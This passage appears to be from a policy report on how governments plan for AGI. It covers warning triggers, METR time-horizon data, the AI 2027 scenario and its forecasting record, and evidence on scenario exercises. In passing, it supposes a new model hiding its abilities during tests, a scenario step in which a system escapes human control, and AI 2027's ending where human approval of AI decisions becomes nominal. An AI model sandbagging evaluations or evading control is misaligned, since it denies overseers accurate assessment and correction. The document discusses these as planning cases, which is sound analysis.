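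Planners can't take every shaping and hedging action at once, so Dewar and colleagues use warning time to help decide which to take now. If planners expect a warning, they ask whether it will come early enough for the action to take effect. If they expect none, they ask whether the action would still help after the assumption had failed. If the answer is no, they should consider acting now. For example, if hiring and vetting testers takes a year but news of a company's internal model is likely to come only three months before release, the government should start hiring now. The confidential channel might take two weeks to set up, so it can wait.

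Shell's planners once chose an unusually clear signpost while considering a huge gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high, and prices might fall if European countries dropped an informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of their gas and oil markets. The planners therefore named possible Soviet reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Dewar and colleagues take this story from a book by Peter Schwartz, which gives no details of how Shell responded.

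### Writing a trigger

People can notice a signpost and still not act, so a useful trigger needs six parts: an indicator, a threshold, a source for the measurement, an owner who must respond, a prepared action, and a date for reviewing the trigger.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI is far away. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A government could turn them into full triggers like this:

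| Part | Software projects | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Length of project that AI completes without help, in hours of skilled human work | Share of a fixed list of research tasks that AI does, weighted by the staff hours each took in 2024 |
| Threshold | 80 hours at a 50% success rate | More than 50% at any leading company |
| Source | METR, or the government's own testers if METR publishes nothing within 60 days of a release | Company reports that an outside evaluator checks |
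| Owner | Head of the testing team | National security adviser |
| Prepared action | Review every plan that assumes AGI after 2035 and hire 20 more testers | Ask companies for access to internal models and brief ministers within 14 days |
| Review date | Every three months | Every three months |

The details matter because measurements can arrive late or change. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that some models may not be measured for a while, or at all. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of 33 models, the estimates moved somewhat, though generally within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). A trigger should therefore name the version of the measurement it uses.

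### Where the two examples stand in late 2026

The software trigger has probably come very close to its 80-hour threshold or passed it, at least on tidy tasks. METR's original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, METR's February figure of 12 hours would grow to about 57 by November. In the two years before February, task lengths doubled closer to every three months, which would give 96 hours. The threshold lies between these two extrapolations.

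There is some reason to distrust the faster, three-month rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The three-month rate starts from a figure of about 4 minutes, so it includes most of the easier range.

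METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who didn't consider any of them useful.

AI's performance on real work may differ from either extrapolation. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results had implied. A security official should still take the benchmark seriously, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. An employment ministry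 would do better to base its trigger on ordinary projects.

The research trigger is harder to judge. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes its main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). The study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

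When AI doubles the speed of research, its share of the work may be above or below half. Suppose a project used to take ten weeks. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project takes five weeks, which is twice as fast. If AI's half still needs two weeks of computing, the project takes seven weeks, and the speed-up is only about 1.4. AI could also take over 80% of the tasks and just double the speed, if those tasks had filled half the time. The METR result is therefore compatible with a share on either side of 50%, and the share depends on whether planners count tasks or hours. Sarma and colleagues recommend that the companies develop standard ways of tracking this themselves, because outsiders would have to guess from indirect signs.

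### False alarms and missed thresholds

Some false alarms come from indicators that aren't genuine. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released, so a trigger tied to its ranking could have fired for a system nobody could use.

Requiring two indicators before acting reduces false alarms but means missing more real changes. Suppose each of two independent indicators has a 20% chance of a false alarm in a given year and an 80% chance of catching a real change. If the government waits for both, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 64% chance of catching a real change. If it responds to either, those chances rise to 36% and 96%. It is sensible to start a cheap review when either indicator passes its threshold, but to require both before spending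 a lot of money.

Warning signs may more often bring too little response than too much. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. They advise against "trip wires" that start a response automatically, because people dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it and the right response depends on the circumstances.

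That is a good argument against automatic bans but a weak one against automatic reviews. The owner of a trigger could have 14 days to publish a decision, even if it is only an explanation for doing nothing. Without such a rule, people can easily decide that each threshold matters less than they once thought. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Outsiders will struggle to check this, because the published version of METR's study omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

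Many thresholds are also too high, because planners set them at the point where they need to be ready and forget how long preparation takes. Suppose the testing team must be fully staffed by the time AI can complete 160-hour projects, and hiring takes a year. If task lengths double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so hiring has to start when AI can complete 20-hour projects. If they double every three months, hiring has to start at 10 hours, and METR's February figure was already above that.

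### Testing one proposal with a story

A score of 7 for staged capacity can rest on a lot of wishful thinking about how the plan would work. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes finding it by having a proposal's advocate write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each point, the advocate asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests. This exercise tests one plan in detail, rather than exploring a range of futures as scenario planning does.

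Suppose the testing team finds that a new model hides its abilities during tests. The company, which has a competitor two months behind, replies that the test was flawed. The minister wants to delay the release but learns that no law allows it. The advocate has to add a legal power to the proposal or explain why the company would agree to wait.

The method can also show that a slogan has no plan behind it. Someone who wants to "beat China" to AGI has to describe what the winner would do with its lead while China rushes to catch up. A plan to retrain office workers may rely on an analogy with earlier machines, but unlike those machines, AGI could also learn the jobs the workers retrain for.

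The AI Futures Project also applies the test to legal liability for AI companies, but less convincingly. In its story, a company racing a Chinese rival must decide whether to keep using a possibly misaligned system, and liability hardly affects the decision. But liability might matter a great deal in a future where criminals misuse products already on sale. The project concedes this, and suggests that supporters of a modest policy look for a story in which the policy makes a difference, then ask how contrived the story had to be.

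Passing the test isn't enough to justify a policy. The project compares the story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand before awarding a contract but shouldn't treat as proof that the builder deserves it. One reader objected that leaders often act from pride or on a whim, so a story in which every government pursues its interests may be less realistic than it looks. A second person could rewrite the story with one leader behaving badly to see whether the policy would still work.

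### Have these exercises changed any decisions?

There is little evidence that scenarios change policy. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its first AI scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. The health department has also adapted the 2026 set. But GO-Science's account includes no example of a policy that changed as a result, and a department can test a plan against five scenarios without changing it.

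The clearest documented change was at the AI Futures Project. While writing a scenario about how the US government should act, its staff wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, much of which didn't exist, so they went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it. They report that this changed their current policy priorities. The example shows how writing a scenario can expose a missing step, but the people whose priorities changed had written the scenario themselves, and they were advising a government rather than making its decisions.

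Older planning methods also lack proof that they work. Dewar and colleagues report that Army planners used assumption-based planning for doctrine and personnel, and they judge it a success because planners found it useful. They also admit that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Even following one plan for years wouldn't prove it without a competing plan for comparison.

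Governments seldom publish what they would have done without an exercise, so some changes may have gone unrecorded. An organiser can make the next workshop's effect easier to judge by asking the client to write down its intended decision, budget and reasons beforehand. Six months later, someone who didn't run the workshop can compare that note with what the client did and ask what else happened in the meantime.

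## How far the results can be trusted

Comparing what a client planned to do before an exercise with what it decided afterwards can show that the exercise changed its mind, but not that the new decision was better. Nobody can yet check whether decisions about AGI were better. The evidence so far comes from experiments with scenarios on other subjects and from the recent record of AI forecasts.

### Experiments with students and transport planners

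Researchers have seldom tested scenario planning. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments on how it affects managers' judgement, all with students. They also cite a field study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and earned more, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

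Two of the student experiments had conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more or less confident in their forecasts. In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), business students estimated ranges for quantities such as a firm's market share, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this was probably an improvement, but the experiment had no control group. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment (1996), which did have one, psychology students forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who read scenarios became more confident than those who didn't. The business students knew more about their subject, which may explain the difference.

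In the third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf (2013), scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded another way. The students also rated their own decisions as better, but these ratings are weak evidence that the decisions had improved.

Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can make too many outcomes seem likely. In experiments he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. They found so many outcomes believable that the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas were more prone to this than those with one big theory, although they were usually better forecasters. Scenarios may therefore help a manager who has considered only one future but worsen the probability estimates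 of an AI researcher who already takes a dozen seriously.

A simple exercise at the end of a workshop could help with both problems. Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the whole range of possible answers to a question into intervals and asked participants how likely each interval was to contain the true answer. In three experiments, this made people significantly less overconfident. Participants in an AGI workshop could spread 100% probability over four periods, such as before 2029, 2029 to 2032, 2033 to 2040, and later or never. The fixed total would also prevent the error that Tetlock found.

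Phadnis and colleagues tested working experts, including company executives and government planners, in one-day workshops at a state transport department, a seaport and a federal transport agency. Each was considering investments for the next 30 years. The experts gave their opinions privately before seeing any scenario and again after hearing how the investments fared in every scenario. At the department and the port, they also did so in between, after working on one scenario.

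At the port, 70% of judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last, but average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. The experts' opinions shifted towards whatever suited the scenario they had just worked on. Of the judgements that changed after the first scenario, 47% became more favourable overall, but 63% did when the group had found the investment useful in that scenario. An official who has just worked through a scenario where AI takes off will probably think better of a large AI testing team, even if she has learned nothing that makes that scenario more likely. She should therefore see the other scenarios before she votes.

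At the federal agency, 27 experts chose strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers that favoured the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% after they had seen all the scenarios. But the workshops had no control group, and the questionnaire pointed out how flexible each strategy was, so some experts may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than the statistical tests suggest. None of the three workshops could show whether the new choices were better.

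### How detail persuades

Suppose a scenario has five steps: AI companies automate most programming, they automate most of their research, a rival government steals the leading model, the two countries race and cut back on safety testing, and a system escapes human control. If the first step is 70% likely, and each later step is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

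The story doesn't feel that unlikely, because each event explains the next. This is an effect of what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, where people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. "Hackers steal an AI model and use it to cause a blackout in 2028" may sound more convincing than "there is a blackout in 2028", but it can't be more probable.

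A sceptic who multiplies the steps can underestimate the risk of losing control, because the 17% covers only this route and others may lead to the same ending. If four other routes had a 10% chance each, and no two of the five could happen together, the total chance would be 57%.

Schoemaker thinks scenarios may help by using one bias against another. A vivid story makes people take seriously a future they had been too confident to consider. This works only if they read vivid stories about several different futures, since a single story may just make them overconfident about that future instead.

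The detail in *AI 2027* made the scenario less likely, as its writers knew. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. For example, they forced themselves to choose specific goals for the AI, though he recalls giving those goals a chance of only perhaps 10% or 20%.

He also explains why writers can't solve the problem by choosing the most likely event at every step. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. The chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A story that follows the best guess for each month would leave the event out, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen at some point. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few strange events. Adding more would have given critics more to mock, since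 each one would have been improbable.

### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* contains many dated numbers, so its predictions can be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment from February 2026, concluded that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%.

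The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average across categories to stop it from dominating. Their choice of the less flattering method counts in their favour.

The AI Futures Project estimated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that by August events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Some of the increase may be because the project had dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had performed poorly.

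The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technological ones. It had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the authors acknowledge doesn't seem to have happened. It also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real gap at the end of 2025 looked more like zero to two months. A government planning for an AI race would probably care more about these predictions than about a benchmark score.

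The story also depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies, which is hard to measure. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimate was that AI made coding 2 times faster. He treated 1.04 times as something like a lower bound, and the average in an internal survey at Anthropic had been 4 times. Readers who believe the lowest figure and readers who believe the highest could disagree about whether the scenario's central event has begun.

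Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their own AGI forecasts both earlier and later. The table shows the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, where AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the figures up to January 2026. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported.

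| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median was therefore already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. The authors saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is their most likely year, but their median can still be 2030 or later. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median and so overstated how much the forecast had changed.

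A reader of *AI 2027* also couldn't tell that two of its main authors, who shared data and models, disagreed by three years. By January 2026 the gap had grown to about four years.

The most detailed criticism concerns the model behind the dates. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the model's code. The model extends METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. In one version, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting point. When one reader of the code set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

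The authors corrected some errors. Lifland accepts several of the criticisms but thinks titotal is too quick to dismiss the value of such forecasts. The time horizon kept up with a central version of the original model through 2025, but fell well behind a faster curve that the authors published by mistake.

That early success is weak evidence about the curve's shape. After one year, this accelerating version gives a time horizon of about 1.9 hours, and a plain exponential with the same starting values gives 1.6. After three years, the accelerating version gives about 9,900 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work, and the exponential gives 64 hours. The two curves lead to very different plans, but measurements from the first year could hardly have told them apart.

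### Forecasters who expected too little

Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress, although *AI 2027* overestimated it. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by different groups in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. This fits the experience of Intelligence Rising, whose designers made AI progress faster than they believed it would be and found that the faster pace was about right.

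Some of the forecasts were far off. Most forecasters on one panel expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

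These misses are less independent than they look. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, so Todd set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He blames many of his misses on this mistake, and anyone else who made it would have missed on many benchmarks at once.

The errors didn't all go in one direction, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A ministry planning for unemployment therefore can't infer from the mathematics results that its own forecasts are also too slow.

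Older predictions give another reason for caution. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts and those of earlier forecasters who had already been proved wrong. Many of the predictions were too early. The last 18 months are better evidence about present systems, but they cover a single burst of progress, and nobody can infer from them how long it will last.

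### Why a scenario set is hard to score

A probability forecast is easy to score. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. After a hundred questions, it is usually clear which forecaster is better.

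A scenario set has no probabilities to put into this formula. If progress is rapid until 2030, GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario won't have happened, but GO-Science never predicted it would. If the world ends up as a mixture of three scenarios, the set may have worked as intended.

Someone could check whether the real outcome fell within the range of the scenario set. If progress turned out to be fast, this would expose a set with no fast-progress scenario, but a set that ran from total stagnation to superintelligence would pass whatever happened. Judging the client's decisions by their results doesn't help much, because the results also depend on luck and other people's choices. A government that prepared for a take-off that never happened may still have made the best decision with the information it had.

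Sarma and colleagues point out that even ordinary AGI forecasts lack settled cases to calibrate against. *AI 2027* was easier to check because it was a single story full of numbers, and so closer to a forecast. A scenario set could include a few dated statements in each story, such as a time horizon or an unemployment rate for the end of next year. Readers would then learn fairly soon which stories were going wrong, although they still wouldn't know whether the set had been useful.

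### Futures that nobody in the room can imagine

A facilitator can persuade a quiet participant to mention an unusual idea, but can't draw out an idea that nobody has. The list of possible outcomes may therefore be incomplete, which is one part of deep uncertainty. Participants can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability of, say, 20%, but they can't test a plan against an outcome they haven't described.

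A government can make some preparations without naming the event they are for. It can keep money in reserve, train staff who can move between departments, and create an emergency power that expires after 30 days. The transport experts' shift towards flexible strategies suggests that scenarios may encourage this kind of preparation. But money held in reserve can't be spent on a known problem, and a government may abuse a power meant for unspecified emergencies.

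### Shared sources and the test of plausibility

People who think a lot about AGI tend to read the same work and meet the same people. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a conference in Berkeley where many attendees were "AGI-pilled" and fewer thought AI was practically useless. The newsletter's writer took part in a role-play that Kokotajlo had organised there.

In mid-2024 Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks he did so at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected it sooner. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of predicting automated coding gave him almost the same date, although he had chosen the main inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards the views they already held.

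A larger group adds little if its members make the same mistakes. If the errors of 16 people have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as that of 16 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.5), or 1.9, independent people. Inviting another 16 similar people would barely raise that number.

Inviting outsiders may not solve this. In Todd's results, superforecasters and the public were less immersed in AI than the researchers and did worse. People in the same circle may agree because they have seen the same good evidence. An organiser can ask each participant for the two facts that most influenced their view and where they learned them. If 12 of the 16 name the same chart, the report should include this, and readers should treat the 12 as one source on that point.

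Participants also have no agreed way to decide whether a scenario is plausible. Lifland says that he and his colleagues never worked out exactly what they were optimising for. They tried for some time to write an ending in which humanity had more than two or three months to make AI safe, but none seemed realistic. This may be because geopolitics makes such an ending unlikely, or because they knew too little about geopolitics to write one. Someone with experience of arms control might have succeeded.

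Predictions that sound absurd can also come true quickly. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made one of the few predictions that anticipated AI's progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A workshop that voted on plausibility that month might well have judged it implausible too.

One defence of voting on plausibility is that a scenario has to pass only a low bar, because excluding a real danger could do far more harm than spending an hour on a silly scenario. But a set has room for only a handful of scenarios, so the group must still choose. Instead of asking whether a scenario is plausible, the group can ask what would have to happen first and when they would notice. People with different intuitions can usually answer those questions, and later events can show who was right.

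### Scenarios that change what they describe

A scenario that reaches the people it describes may make its own events more likely, an effect planners sometimes ignore. *AI 2027* attracted almost a million visitors to its website within weeks, and its authors spoke at Harvard and OpenAI. An official who reads that China will steal America's best model may push for a faster American programme, and Chinese officials may speed up their own in response.

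Conversely, if a government slows AI development because of a warning, the warning has worked but its dates will look wrong. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer than leaving the matter open, as the group admits it did before, but after a deliberate slowdown nobody could tell whether the original dates had been right.

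A harsher criticism is that AGI scenarios feed hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI's promises are almost impossible to check because they are vague and concern the distant future. In this account, scenarios, prototypes and technical documents make the promised technology seem real and urgent. This attracts investors, whose money makes the promise more believable and attracts more investors. Meanwhile, regulation starts to look outdated, and private companies present themselves as the proper guardians of humanity's future.

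The argument draws on statements by AGI's promoters and doesn't measure whether any scenario raised investment or weakened a law. Its claim that their promises can't be verified also no longer fully holds. *AI 2027* made dozens of statements that people could check within a year. It predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion. Investors can now consider actual earnings as well as scenarios.

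The political part of the criticism is harder to dismiss. In *AI 2027*, a committee of government and company officials votes on whether to slow down, and the fate of humanity depends on the result. Readers may conclude that parliaments, courts and most countries don't matter. An investor could also conclude that the technology is immensely powerful, though the story doesn't read like an advertisement, since almost everyone dies in one of its endings.

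A better response is to publish several scenarios from people with different interests, say who paid for each, and include one in which ordinary democratic institutions make a difference. Staying silent wouldn't solve the problem, because AI companies would go on publishing their own visions of the future. Lifland had hoped that *AI 2027* would prompt others to publish good alternatives, and was disappointed by how few did. It has two endings, partly to avoid suggesting too much confidence in one. Lifland concedes that the title undermined this, because many readers remembered only the year.

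### Scenarios that age within months

GO-Science decided in less than three years that its first AI scenarios needed replacing, and individual forecasts change much faster. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

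A long story is also hard to revise. When Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later before publication, the authors kept most of the scenario's dates because moving the main events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. A government report that needs approval from six departments will be even slower to revise.

Its authors can reply that the order of events may be right even if the dates are wrong. They recommend writing a detailed path, waiting, measuring how fast real events are following it, and adjusting the rest. If an event comes 24 months after the start of the story and real events move at 65% of the story's speed, it should come after 24 ÷ 0.65, or about 37 months. At 90%, it should come after about 27 months. Counting from April 2025, the event moves from April 2027 to May 2028 at 65% speed, or to July 2027 at 90%.

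This works only if everything slows down together. AI companies' revenue has exceeded *AI 2027*'s forecast, while China's consolidation hasn't happened. A plan that relied on China acting first would need new reasoning as well as new dates. An organiser can prepare by keeping each scenario's dates in a separate table and marking the decisions that depend on the order of two events, so the group knows which decisions to reopen if the order changes.

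### When AI does much of the planning

AI can already do some of the work that planners once needed human forecasters for. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with one of the AI companies writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He adds that tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests of who is better.

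Planners mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if they chose one policy instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests about a year earlier. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought the AIs were still behind the best humans.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a minister asks when AGI will arrive if her government restricts chip exports, and the forecaster gives an earlier date than without the restriction. The date may be earlier because governments are more likely to restrict exports when AGI already looks close, not because the restriction speeds up AGI. The minister needs to know what the restriction would cause, and tournaments in which forecasters predict only what will happen don't test that.

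The plans may also be wrong about who will do the planning. A scenario from 2026 might give a committee of officials three months to study a new system and recommend a response. By the time the plan is needed, an AI might write the options in minutes, and rival governments might already be acting on advice from their own AIs. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, people still formally approve decisions, but the AIs are so much more capable that the approval means little. An AI's advice would be hardest to check on the most important question, which is whether that AI can be trusted.

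Planning now can still be useful. Better AI may improve the later plans, and people can decide in advance how much to rely on it. A government could require advice from two models made by different developers on any decision about AI, test both on questions with known answers, and bar either from judging the safety of its own developer's systems. Officials could also practise making one important decision a year without AI, so that some people keep the skill.
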